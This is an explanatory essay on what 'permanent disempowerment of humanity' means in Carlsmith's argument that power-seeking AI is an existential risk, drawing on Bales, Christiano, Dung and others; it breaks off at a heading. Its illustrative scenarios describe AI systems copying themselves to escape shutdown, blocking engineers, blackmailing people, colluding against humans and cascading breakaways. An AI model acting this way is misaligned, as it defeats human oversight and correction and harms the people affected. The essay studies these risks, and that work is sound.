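# What counts as the permanent disempowerment of humanity in the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk

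## The six-premise argument and its fifth premise

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or irreversibly ruin humanity's future in some other way. One version of the worry is that AI systems will seek power. Money, computing hardware, political influence and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so an AI system that plans ahead in pursuit of the wrong goal has an incentive to secure them and to resist people who try to take them away.

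Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this worry into an argument whose steps a critic can accept or reject one at a time. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that funds work on such risks. In plain words, the six premises are that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them.
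2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do seek it but look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, taken together, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
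6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith picked 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The reasoning depends heavily on what the fifth premise requires, but not on the date. That premise might still be false even if an AI system escaped its operators, stole a fortune or took over a country's power stations.

Each premise after the first is conditional on the ones before it. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The chance that a particular house burns down this year is tiny; the chance that it burns down given that the kitchen is already on fire is not. With an upright bar for "given", the probability that all six premises hold is:

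P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

Carlsmith's figures for the six premises multiplied out to about 5 percent in 2021, and he raised his overall estimate above 10 percent in May 2022. The fifth premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so it assumes that dangerous systems are already causing harm. Someone who trusts companies to keep such systems off the market has a reason to doubt the fourth premise, but can't use that reason again to doubt the fifth, which assumes the companies have already failed.

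### Systems, misalignment and correction

The first premise is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. With that model it can predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if, for example, it had more computing power or someone tried to switch it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, doesn't qualify because, although it plans, it models only the game. A system that handled a company's long-term strategy from start to finish could qualify, even if it consisted of several simpler programs that weren't APS systems on their own.

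This bar is deliberately low. Carlsmith says he errs on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even together. A reader can therefore accept that APS systems will exist without accepting that they could overpower anyone. Beating the best individual experts at a task also falls well short of beating the best human organisations with the best available tools, including AI tools that work as intended.

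Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour misaligned when it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI trader that tries to make money for its owner but loses it on a bad forecast is not misaligned, because its objective is right and its mistake is a false belief about a stock. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee cleverly stealing from the company than one giving a poor presentation.

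Misaligned power-seeking is narrower. It covers an AI system's active efforts to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, where those efforts arise from problems with its objectives. Carlsmith describes a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and people in the other town may suffer badly, but the system has not sought power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or blocked the engineers who came to disconnect it. Misaligned power-seeking can also be minor. Carlsmith mentions a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as people tell it.

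He calls it correction when people notice such behaviour and prevent the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. For example, a laboratory corrects its AI system when staff see the system try to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down.

### From a trillion dollars to the loss of power

By the fifth premise, the argument already supposes that correction has failed at least once, badly enough to meet the fourth premise's threshold of a trillion dollars of damage in 2021 money. On Carlsmith's figures, a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the cost of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. It is also only a sixteenth of the $16 trillion that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated Covid-19 would cost the United States alone. Humans were still running the world's governments, armies and companies at the end of the pandemic,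 so damage far above the threshold can occur without any lasting transfer of power.

The amount of damage an AI system does also doesn't determine how much power it gains. A system might wreck a trillion dollars' worth of infrastructure in a week, then lose everything it had gained when engineers shut it down. Another might gain a great deal of power with little destruction, since, as Carlsmith points out, its main route to power could be peaceful, such as selling valuable goods and services. The fifth premise therefore describes a different kind of outcome from the fourth, as well as a larger one. Carlsmith calls the move from the fourth premise to the fifth "an extra step" in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022.

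The sixth premise is that the resulting loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures still open to civilisation. Carlsmith spends little time on it and remarks in the talk that it is "rarely the crux". He can do so because the fifth premise already claims so much, and any weakening of it would leave more for the sixth to establish. If the fifth premise required only that humans lose a good deal of power for ten years, it would be easier to believe, but the sixth would become very doubtful, since civilisations have recovered from bad decades before.

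What the fifth premise requires, in the report's numbered statement, is that some of the misaligned power-seeking "scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". That clause contains four conditions:

- *Disempowering*: humans must lose power, which is a different thing from losing money, safety or comfort.
- *In aggregate*: the effects of many AI systems count together, so no single system has to take over.
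- *Nearly all*: the tilde is shorthand for "approximately", and it keeps a few unaffected people from making the premise false.
- *Permanently*: the loss must last.

Unlike most of the other terms, aggregation makes the premise easier to satisfy. Someone can think that no single AI system could ever dominate the world and still accept the premise. The tilde also makes it easier to satisfy, but to a lesser extent. Permanence makes it much harder to satisfy, because it excludes every loss of power that humans later reverse, however complete the loss was.

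### How the wording varies

These qualifiers appear in some versions of the argument and not in others, both in Carlsmith's own writing and in other people's. A version of the report less than half as long appeared as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). Thorstad's critique of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), takes the six premises from that chapter and lists two changes, which are adding labels and dropping the conditional form. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the argument to sort the evidence for its parts.

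| Where | Wording | Qualifiers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, numbered premise | "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" (with "in aggregate") | none |
| Carlsmith, abstract | "the full disempowerment of humanity" | in aggregate, nearly, permanently |
| Carlsmith, comments on probabilities | "the complete disempowerment of humanity" | in aggregate, nearly, permanently |
| 2025 chapter, as Thorstad gives it | "the full disempowerment of humanity" | in aggregate, nearly, permanently |
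| Hadshar | "permanent human disempowerment" | in aggregate, nearly all |

Taken literally, these are different claims. If AI systems ruled every human being for ten years and people then won back control, "full disempowerment" and "complete disempowerment" would both have happened, but the numbered premise would be false. If AI systems took permanent control everywhere except one remote island whose inhabitants still governed themselves, the numbered premise would be true, but a strict reader could deny that the disempowerment was full.

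"Full" is also ambiguous in a way that "~all" is not. It might describe how many people lose power, or how much power each of them loses. On the second reading, the short wording is more demanding than the numbered premise, which doesn't specify how much power each person must lose. The first reading fits the rest of the report better, because when Carlsmith discusses competition between humans and AI systems, he describes the key risk as one in which "~all humans" lose power, "permanently and collectively". But none of the wordings specifies how much power a person must lose to be counted among them.

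Hadshar's version has the opposite gap. It requires the disempowerment to be permanent but doesn't specify how much of humanity must lose power, so a lasting loss of power by the people of one country would arguably be enough. Hadshar surely doesn't intend this, since the next step in the restated argument is that permanent human disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. The paper's appendix sets the two arguments side by side, with a warning that Hadshar's claims are closely related to Carlsmith's premises but not identical.

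Carlsmith's premise concerns what would follow if the first four premises were true. Thorstad also drops this condition, which turns the premise into an unconditional prediction that a person could reject simply for doubting that anyone will build APS systems by 2070. His critique does restore what the short wording omits. He thinks defenders of the argument must establish that AI systems would be likely to pursue certain values to a degree that, if successful, led to the "permanent and existentially catastrophic disempowerment of humanity".

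The wording "existentially catastrophic" has a different problem, which is that it puts the sixth premise inside the fifth. Carlsmith does much the same in an appendix, where a three-premise version of the argument has AI systems disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". Anyone who accepts a premise worded this way must also accept that the result is a catastrophe. But the threshold then has no description of its own, and one would have to know whether a loss of power ruins the future before one could tell whether it is large enough. With the six-premise version, a reader can at least ask the two questions separately.

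The short forms seem to be abbreviations rather than changes of mind. Carlsmith's announcement of the shorter version quotes its conclusion, which describes the risk as that of living to see the human species "permanently and involuntarily disempowered". The later text therefore keeps permanence, even though its premise omits it. The numbered premise already covers "involuntarily", since misaligned power-seeking is unintended by definition, so the word doesn't add a fifth condition. If humanity chose with full knowledge to share power with AI systems, that would not make the premise true, and Carlsmith allows that it might even be the right choice. The numbered premise is the most exact statement of the threshold, so the other versions should be judged against it.

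### A system that nobody can remove

Carlsmith's example of a difficult correction is an AI system that has hacked into computers around the world and copied itself onto an unknown number of them. In a later footnote, he imagines so many back-up copies that destroying them all would require an extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. If people decide that such a measure would do more harm than the system itself, the system keeps at least the computing power it has taken, and correction has failed. But the case, as described, does not settle whether any of the four conditions is met.

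The owners of the affected machines have lost some control over their hardware, but whether humans have lost power in a sense that matters to the argument depends on what the copies do there. If the copies lie dormant or quietly use spare processor time, voters, firms and governments still decide the same things they did before. The software's spread to every country doesn't establish near-totality either, because the people who are worse off for it might be few. The effects of all the copies count together, along with those of any other misaligned systems, but the story describes only one contributor and gives no total.

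Permanence is the condition most likely to mislead, because the copied system's presence really is permanent, or close to it. The premise concerns a permanent loss of human power, and people might live alongside the copies indefinitely without losing control of their affairs, as they live with diseases they have never eradicated. However, Carlsmith thinks that a world in which humans have to share power with misaligned systems they cannot correct "has likely become quite dire", because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power and continuing opportunities to do it. The copied system could therefore plausibly lead to permanent disempowerment, and how close it has come to doing so depends on what people can still decide for themselves.

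## What it means for humanity to lose power

Carlsmith does not define disempowerment, but in a footnote he loosely defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. This includes money, computers, weapons, skilled workers and a sympathetic government minister. The definition helps explain why an AI system would seek power. It is less helpful for the fifth premise, which is about people losing power, because it doesn't specify how much they must lose or what to compare the loss with.

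He comes closest to explaining what losing power means when he compares humanity's position to that of chimpanzees. No single person or institution rules the world, and humans compete with each other all the time, yet chimpanzees are "still disempowered relative to humans". Humanity could likewise lose power to many AI systems that compete among themselves, since what matters to him is whether humans "have been left out". So the loss depends at least partly on how much power humans have compared with AI systems, not only on how much they have compared with their own past.

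The comparison with chimpanzees is ambiguous because chimpanzees lack power in several ways, and it is unclear which is the human equivalent. A chimpanzee in a laboratory does what people make it do. One whose forest has been logged may be unable to find food, even if it never meets a human. One in a well-run reserve may live as well as any chimpanzee ever has, but a ministry decides whether the reserve will exist next year. Chimpanzees also never had a civilisation to run, so they are an example of lacking power, whereas the fifth premise is about losing it.

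Other writers use the comparison with chimpanzees to suggest that creating more intelligent agents is dangerous, an argument Carlsmith calls "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape many features of the AI systems they build.

### Three kinds of disempowerment

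In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) separates different meanings of "disempowerment", starting from an old distinction between "power over" and "power to". One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. A person has "power to", in his sense, to the extent that they can do a wide range of things themselves.

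Power over someone doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the position to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. Illegitimate power over someone, which Bales calls *domination*, does disempower them. He mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people subject to it. An AI system that made people build its data centres by threatening to cut off their electricity would clearly be dominating them.

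*Incapacitation* is a loss of "power to", specifically the capacity to build a flourishing life. Such a life requires food and shelter, but also friends and something worth doing. AI systems could incapacitate billions of people without giving anyone orders, for example by covering most of the world's farmland with solar panels.

*Disenfranchisement*, in Bales's sense, happens when humanity as a species loses whatever influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation. AI systems might decide which laws apply, what scientists study and who settles other planets, while people go on living comfortably. To count as disenfranchised, humanity must have no influence through democratic consultation, the whims of a single human dictator, or any other process in which humans play a central part. Humanity under a human tyrant is therefore not disenfranchised, however little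 say everyone else has.

He also mentions a case just outside his categories, in which AI systems could shape what people want and believe, and so steer civilisation through human decisions that look free. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which is about disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants, defines something similar for a single user. By its definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them with a distorted view of reality, or with value judgements or actions that aren't authentically their own. In the paper's example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. They talk it over with an assistant and, without noticing any pressure, come to rank economic needs above the environment, or the reverse.

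An AI assistant misleading one person in one conversation is much less than what the fifth premise describes, because it doesn't determine what that person can still do. Someone badly misled about a forest could still vote the next day to restrict the company that made the assistant. Even millions of such conversations wouldn't mean that humanity had lost power unless AI systems could also reliably steer what people decided together.

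### From AI systems' gains to human losses

Bales thinks the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it uses "power" in two senses. The inference works only for kinds of power that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, such as domination, because nobody can dominate without dominating someone. It doesn't work for "power to", the ability to do things, which one person can gain without anyone else losing it. If a researcher develops a cure for cancer and gets rich from it, the money lets the researcher do more, but the patients can do more as well.

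The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it would help them with nearly any goal. This reason concerns power to do things, which is how Carlsmith's footnote defines power. Even if power over others always disempowers somebody, it doesn't follow that humans will lose power when AI systems gain power to do things.

Carlsmith switches between the two senses. In his fourth premise AI systems "seek power", but in the abstract they "seek power over humans", which is more than the footnote supports. This inconsistency does little to weaken his argument, because he makes human disempowerment a separate premise rather than deducing it from the success of AI systems. He also warns that getting from seeking power to having it is "non-trivial", especially on a large scale. Bales argues that there is then a further step, from AI systems having power to humans lacking it.

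The inference also fails in the other direction, because people can lose power that no AI system gains. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) discuss all three of Bales's kinds and regard them as close to their own subject. They define control in terms of people's own goals rather than control over a machine, so someone is in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because they can't cook. On this definition, people could lose a great deal of control if AI systems threw food distribution into chaos, even if no system ended up running anything.

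Chin and colleagues, however, describe degrees of loss rather than a threshold. They hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a group can lose a minor kind of control and keep a more important one. They also think that AI systems far below superhuman ability can already cause some loss of control. If some loss were enough to satisfy the fifth premise, the premise would be true today, and nobody would call the result an existential catastrophe.

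### What would turn one into the other

Bales suggests that AI systems might seek power over people as a means to their other goals, either to use human labour or to stop people from switching them off or building a rival. But even an AI system with power over people might not seriously disempower them. It could simply pay them for their work. Whether that would be domination depends on one's theory. On one view that Allen discusses, power over someone is domination unless the holder uses it for that person's benefit, so an AI employer pursuing its own goals would be dominating its workers. On another, it wouldn't be domination if the workers did in fact benefit. And to stop humans from being a threat, AI systems might need only to restrict a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do.

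So Bales looks for further conditions that would have to hold. One is that some AI systems have *broadly scoped* goals, which cover long periods and large scales. One trading system might aim to make as much money as possible, by any means and for ever, while another might aim only to advise, within the next minute, on whether to buy a particular stock. Only the first has much reason to extract every hour of work it can from people, to treat minor interference as a threat, or to care what civilisation looks like in a century. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such goals. The earlier premises don't settle it, since Carlsmith says explicitly that an APS system's objectives need not be long-term.

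The case is also much simpler if force works better than trade. Countries sometimes take what they want by war, but even the winner suffers losses, and trading partners who fight can lose their trade. An AI system that attacked people could expect them to fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. In a multipolar scenario, where no single system dominates, people might also find allies among the other AI systems. Bales doesn't think peaceful dealings would make humans safe. He mentions critics who accuse the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to gain power over other countries. But anyone who expects AI systems to do the same to humans has to explain how they would do it and how much power they would gain.

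The same disagreement came up over *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung 2024), which argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objected that standard economic models already treat people and countries as caring nothing for one another, and still don't predict war as the norm. In his view, misaligned goals alone give no reason to expect AI systems to fight.

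Another commenter replied that war can still break out when the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI side puts its chances at 99 percent, humans put theirs at 50 percent, and the winner would take everything, then each side will insist on at least the share it expects from a war, leaving aside the losses from fighting. No settlement can satisfy both, because their demands add up to 149 percent of what there is to divide. Barnett accepted that human irrationality could cause such a war, but not that war was the likely outcome. Neither had evidence about AI systems of this kind, so the models mostly show what would have to go wrong for a war to start.

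Bales's remaining condition is that an AI system be capable enough to gain power over humans but not so capable that it has no use for that power. He calls this range the Goldilocks zone. A system above it may have no use for power over humans because it does every job better than they can and has nothing to fear from them. If capabilities improve smoothly, AI systems should pass through the zone at some point, although any resulting disempowerment might be temporary. But the zone might not exist, since any system able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need anything from it.

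AI systems could also disempower people without seeking power over them, by taking the resources people live on. A system that steals metal or uses up the deposits that are easy to reach leaves others with less, although one that invents a better way of mining may leave everyone with more. This route doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because a system can have reason to take land or energy whether the people who use it are helpful or dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, gave the extreme version when he wrote that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". This route does depend heavily on broadly scoped goals, because a system with a modest goal needs only modest resources.

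Bales concludes that AI systems would have to gain an enormous amount of power before humans lost theirs in the most radical ways. He finds the case for disempowerment relatively strong if one assumes that AI systems are far more capable than humans and pursue unlimited goals without restraint. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled.

The first four premises of Carlsmith's argument include the claims that AI systems plan, that people have failed to give some of them the right objectives, and that those systems seek power in harmful ways. The premises don't imply that any system has unlimited goals or that force would serve its goals better than trade. A trillion dollars of damage would be some evidence that AI systems weren't dealing with people peacefully, but the damage might also come from a few thefts and a ruined power grid.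 Someone can therefore accept the first four premises but question whether AI systems would have a reason to push humanity aside, and so doubt the fifth.

### Which kind the fifth premise requires

Carlsmith wrote three years before Bales and doesn't use these categories, but disenfranchisement fits his argument best. His sixth premise is about the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach, which depend on who makes the large decisions. People could lose control of those decisions and still be well fed. He wants humans to keep control at least until they have "the maturity to really understand what is at stake" in different futures, including ones in which they share power with AI systems.

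Suppose that misaligned AI systems have taken over every government, army and laboratory, but treat people generously. People are healthy and rich, and spend their time as they like, but the largest decision they can affect is where to live. They have been disenfranchised, though not incapacitated, and this should count as disempowerment for the purposes of the fifth premise. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise say that humanity is permanently disempowered when it has lost both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it, and that this could happen to a prosperous population. A reader who thinks this world isn't so bad has a reason to doubt the sixth premise, rather than to deny that humanity has been disempowered.

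Not every use of AI counts as a loss of power. For Sienicki and Sienicki, people need a practical ability, through their institutions, to challenge decisions, shape the important objectives and change the arrangements under which AI systems work. They don't need to supervise every action or understand every machine. A city that lets software run its traffic lights has given up nothing important if the council can replace the software. The paper represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but it gives no method for measuring that number and no universal cut-off. It also leaves open how to count influence that a few people have and most don't. No published definition sets the exact level of influence below which humanity counts as disempowered.

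Human influence also doesn't have to be well organised. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses countries stuck in an endless arms race as an example of every actor being disempowered at once, because none of them wanted the result. That is a fair use of the word, but it can't be what the fifth premise means. Countries in an arms race are still human institutions making human decisions, however bad. Humans also failed to coordinate long before computers existed, so if that were enough, humanity would already have been disempowered then.

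The case is harder if AI systems could control people but choose not to. This can still be domination on Bales's definition, because he follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in holding that illegitimate power over someone depends on what its holder can do, whether or not they ever do it. Bales thinks it relatively clear that AI systems with enough wealth, weapons and political power would dominate humans in this potential sense, so he spends most of the paper on whether they would actively use that power. The fifth premise would be considerably easier to satisfy if potential domination were enough, and none of the arguments about trade or the Goldilocks zone would count against it.

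Mere ability seems too weak a test, though. A democracy's army could overthrow the government, but the citizens aren't powerless, because the army takes orders from people they can vote out. What matters is why the stronger party holds back. If AI systems leave people alone because they accept human authority, humans still have the final say. But if the systems hold back only because nothing people currently want gets in their way, parliaments may go on meeting, but their laws stand only on matters the systems don't care about. People are then much like the chimpanzees in the reserve, who can settle everything among themselves except whether the reserve stays open. Carlsmith doesn't discuss such a case, but on the chimpanzee comparison it should count as disempowerment.

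### Extinction

If misaligned AI systems killed everyone in order to gain or keep power, there would be nobody left to influence anything, so extinction of this kind is a form of disempowerment. (Bales allows for one strange exception, in which humans make a plan that AI systems carry out after everybody is dead.) But it is only one form. Carlsmith names widespread destruction, coercion "and even extinction" as one salient route to disempowering humans, and peaceful means are another. It follows that, for misaligned power-seeking over any given period:

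P(human extinction) ≤ P(disempowerment of humanity)

The gap could be large. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humans live all over the planet, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and might adapt after their institutions had collapsed. Anyone arguing for extinction has to explain how AI systems would reach the last survivors. The fifth premise needs no such explanation, because scattered survivors with no influence over the world's future would already have lost power. This difference is easy to miss in some summaries. Dung's abstract, for example, uses the phrase "the permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction", and a reader who mistakes the example for the definition will think the claim less likely than it is.

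Disenfranchisement would also make extinction more likely later. Bales notes that people who care whether humanity survives now make many of the world's decisions, which protects everyone else. If AI systems that didn't care took over those decisions, that protection would be gone.

AI could contribute to human extinction without making the fifth premise true. If terrorists used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, that would be an existential catastrophe, but no AI system would have sought power.

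### Richer, with a smaller share

People could lose power relative to AI systems while gaining it in absolute terms. Suppose AI systems multiplied the world's income by 1,000, while the human share of it fell from 100 percent to 1 percent. People could then buy 10 times as much as before (0.01 × 1,000 = 10).

Barnett's main objection to Dung was that the word "disempowerment" covers both acceptable and terrible outcomes. In one of his two scenarios, humans receive less than 1 percent of world income but live very well, and AI systems generally treat them decently. In the other, AI systems keep humans permanently poor and oppressed. Barnett considers the first acceptable and more or less the default outcome, and he thinks the second is less likely. He complained that someone could argue that one of the two will happen and then treat this as proof of the terrible one. Dung agreed that his definition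 could have been clearer and said he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction.

Carlsmith can't give the same answer, because his fifth premise doesn't mention oppression. The objection is less of a problem for him, since he argues separately that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. But this helps only if "disempowerment" means the same thing in the fifth and sixth premises. If comfortable people with a small share of power are enough to make the fifth premise true, he has to show that their future would also be a catastrophe to support the sixth.

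A small share of income doesn't by itself disempower people. AI systems could earn nearly all the income in a society whose laws still gave humans the final say over how those systems operate. Income matters here because it can buy influence over shared decisions. Everyone can become richer at once, but they can't all have the final say on what to do with the Moon. Absolute gains can therefore make up for a relative loss in the case of incapacitation, because a flourishing life depends mostly on what a person has, but not in the case of disenfranchisement.

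Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between relative and absolute loss in *Gradual Disempowerment*, although they argue that humanity could lose power without any AI system seeking it. In their extreme examples of absolute disempowerment in culture, machines produce art and ideas faster than people can understand them, or manipulate people so reliably that human judgement no longer matters. People would then have lost abilities they have now, as well as their lead over machines.

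Bales describes a case in which humanity suffers an extreme relative loss of power but no absolute loss. Humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing civilisation, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. They might leave the Earth alone out of slight concern for humans, or because humans have weapons that would make an attack too damaging to them. People have lost nothing compared with today, since nobody now governs any other star. But they have no say over nearly all of civilisation's future, and Bales considers them largely disenfranchised.

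Whether this would satisfy the fifth premise depends on the comparison. Bales defines disenfranchisement by the influence humanity would otherwise have had, which seems the better comparison for an argument about the long-term future. By that standard, the people of Earth have lost most of the influence they could have had, but they still have real power, and whether they are disempowered is a matter of judgement. Bales doesn't decide. He thinks it is more reasonable to call them disempowered the worse the outcome is, but then we would have to judge how good the AI systems' civilisation was before we could tell whether humans had lost power. Carlsmith's six-premise version separates those questions, so a reader should first ask who decides what happens to the galaxy, and then whether they decide well.

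## How power-seeking by many systems adds up

Humanity could lose its influence over the future without any single AI system gaining it. Because the fifth premise concerns power-seeking in aggregate, a misaligned system can contribute to humanity's disempowerment even if it couldn't cause it alone, isn't trying to cause it, and is no stronger than the systems around it.

People who write about AI risk have often imagined a different scenario, in which one misaligned system comes to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a unipolar scenario. Carlsmith also counts multipolar scenarios, so he doesn't assume that AI capabilities will suddenly jump or that one system will get far ahead of the rest.

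He writes that humanity's position would be "tenuous" if basically all of the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and also drove and controlled most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. Misaligned power-seeking might be this widespread because nobody had found a way to prevent it that companies could afford to use.

Either condition alone would be less dangerous. If misaligned systems were common but contributed little to growth, people would have more resources every year to contain them with. If AI systems produced most of the growth but did what people intended, at least no system would be trying to stop people from directing it. When both conditions hold, the balance of power can shift without theft or violence. Suppose misaligned systems control a tenth of the world economy, and their part grows by 30 percent a year while the rest grows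 by 3 percent. Within ten years they will control more than half of the economy, whether there is one such system or ten thousand.

Humanity's position in such a world would be tenuous, but people might still command the armies and pass laws that the AI systems obeyed. Meeting the two conditions is therefore a warning that the threshold may be near, but it doesn't mean humanity has crossed it.

### Separate gains that nobody reverses

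The simplest way for power-seeking to add up is for many systems to each take a little power. Carlsmith compares deploying a risky AI system to emitting carbon. The company that deploys the system gets the profit, while everyone shares the danger. Any one deployment may add little to that danger, because the system will probably behave well, or couldn't do much harm if it didn't. Deploying can therefore make sense for each company even if the combined result is terrible.

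As the number of systems grows, so do the chance of a failure and the combined effects of failures. Suppose each of 1,000 systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeking power in a misaligned way, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But the combined effects matter more, because a single failure would still fall far short of permanently disempowering humanity. One system might hide stolen money in a shell company, while another copies itself onto rented servers and a third blackmails the managers of a port into keeping it in charge. Each system keeps what it has gained unless somebody takes it back, so these gains can accumulate even if the systems have no information about one another.

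Real AI systems wouldn't fail independently, though, because many would be trained in similar ways and some would be copies of the same model. Thousands of systems would often share the same flaw. This makes it less likely that any failure occurs, but makes the total much larger if one does.

For separate gains to reach the threshold, AI systems would have to hold on to them better than human criminals do. Criminals keep some of what they steal, but they haven't gained control of the world. Police recover some of the loot, and thieves spend the rest, grow old and fall out with one another. An AI system with long-term goals might do better, since it could keep reinvesting its money and computing power for decades. But Carlsmith lists things that could hold such a system back, including monitoring by banks and computing centres, better cyber defences, and the difficulty of hiding factories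 and laboratories.

### Cooperation and rivalry among AI systems

AI systems working together could do things that none of them could do alone. Carlsmith thinks even a specialised APS system could be very dangerous. One system might spread by hacking, another might design a virus, and another might swing an election. A group with all these skills would be more dangerous still, because the system that hacks could steal computing power for the rest while the one that persuades kept governments from responding. He thinks well-coordinated specialised systems can act much like a single general-purpose agent.

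Copies of one system might share information and coordinate much better than human groups do. Carlsmith can also imagine systems with quite different objectives cooperating against humans, but that looks harder. They might all benefit if people could no longer switch them off, but each would have to rely on the others not to reveal the plan, and people could reward a system that revealed it. The better the systems are at making agreements they can't break, the more their cooperation resembles a takeover by one system.

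AI systems could also disempower people while competing with each other. Suppose two systems are fighting for control of a region's electricity. Each takes over whatever power stations it can, starting with the ones people guard badly. They eventually settle by dividing the grid between them, and no human takes part in the talks. Neither system was trying to disempower anyone except its rival, but people would then have no say over the grid, which would put them in the position of Carlsmith's chimpanzees.

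People would find it hard to compete with power-seeking AI systems if making a system safe took much more money or time, or made it much less capable. Researchers call this burden an alignment tax. A government that used only AI systems it had good reason to trust might have to accept slower or weaker ones. Carlsmith points out that this would put it at a disadvantage against the systems it was trying to defend itself from.

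Rivalry between AI systems could also help people, because a system that takes too much power gives the others a reason to stop it. But rivalry protects people only when some powerful system benefits from protecting them. Otherwise the systems could keep each other in check and still divide control over people, as two evenly matched empires can divide a small country between them.

### How a few failures could set off many

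A misaligned system may behave well for years because breaking the rules isn't worth the risk. Carlsmith suggests that it could stop if other misaligned systems disrupted civilisation enough to make cooperation less attractive, so a few failures could cause many more.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system would achieve 2 units of its goal by continuing to cooperate, 10 by successfully breaking away, and none if it tried to break away and people stopped it. Breaking away is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20 percent, because 0.2 × 10 = 2. In normal times the chance is 10 percent, so the system cooperates. Then other systems cause a wave of blackouts and frauds, investigators can't keep up, and the chance rises to 30 percent. The system breaks away, which adds to the disorder and raises the chance for the remaining systems to 35 percent. If the next system needs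 a chance of 33 percent, it breaks away too, but if it needs 40 percent, the cascade stops there. Small differences between systems could therefore determine whether the disruption is brief or leads to a collapse.

Carlsmith cites the second of two scenarios in *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Christiano (2019), as an example of how uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe. In this scenario, developers create AI systems by searching through huge numbers of possible ones and keeping those that perform well. Some of these may happen to seek influence, either for its own sake or for some other goal. Training won't necessarily weed them out, because performing well is also a good way to gain influence. Christiano compares them to the "greedy" patterns that spread in competitive economies and natural ecosystems.

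At first such systems gain influence by being useful. They make money for their owners and give sensible advice, so people consult them more. Now and then one fails openly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People deal with each failure as it comes up, but they depend on AI systems more and more, until society could not recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack causes a few systems to stop behaving as intended. This makes the crisis worse, more systems do the same, and humans lose control.

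Much of the build-up could go unnoticed. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a world that people find hard to understand because AI systems are numerous, think quickly and have seen far more data about their fields than any person has. People might even have automated the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it.

No system in Christiano's story has to plan the collapse or be able to cause it alone. The systems gain influence separately over years, and the cascade then turns that influence into a general loss of control. If people never regained control, the fifth premise would be true.

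Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a small precedent for the speed of such a collapse. Automated trading had taken years to spread, but the Flash Crash of May 2010 was over in less than half an hour. One very large order to sell stock-market futures set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, and the main US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value before rebounding. The crash is decent evidence that programs can amplify each other's behaviour without coordinating, but not that they can take power this way, because the algorithms weren't seeking power and the market recovered almost at once.

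### Why Dung's argument covers fewer worlds

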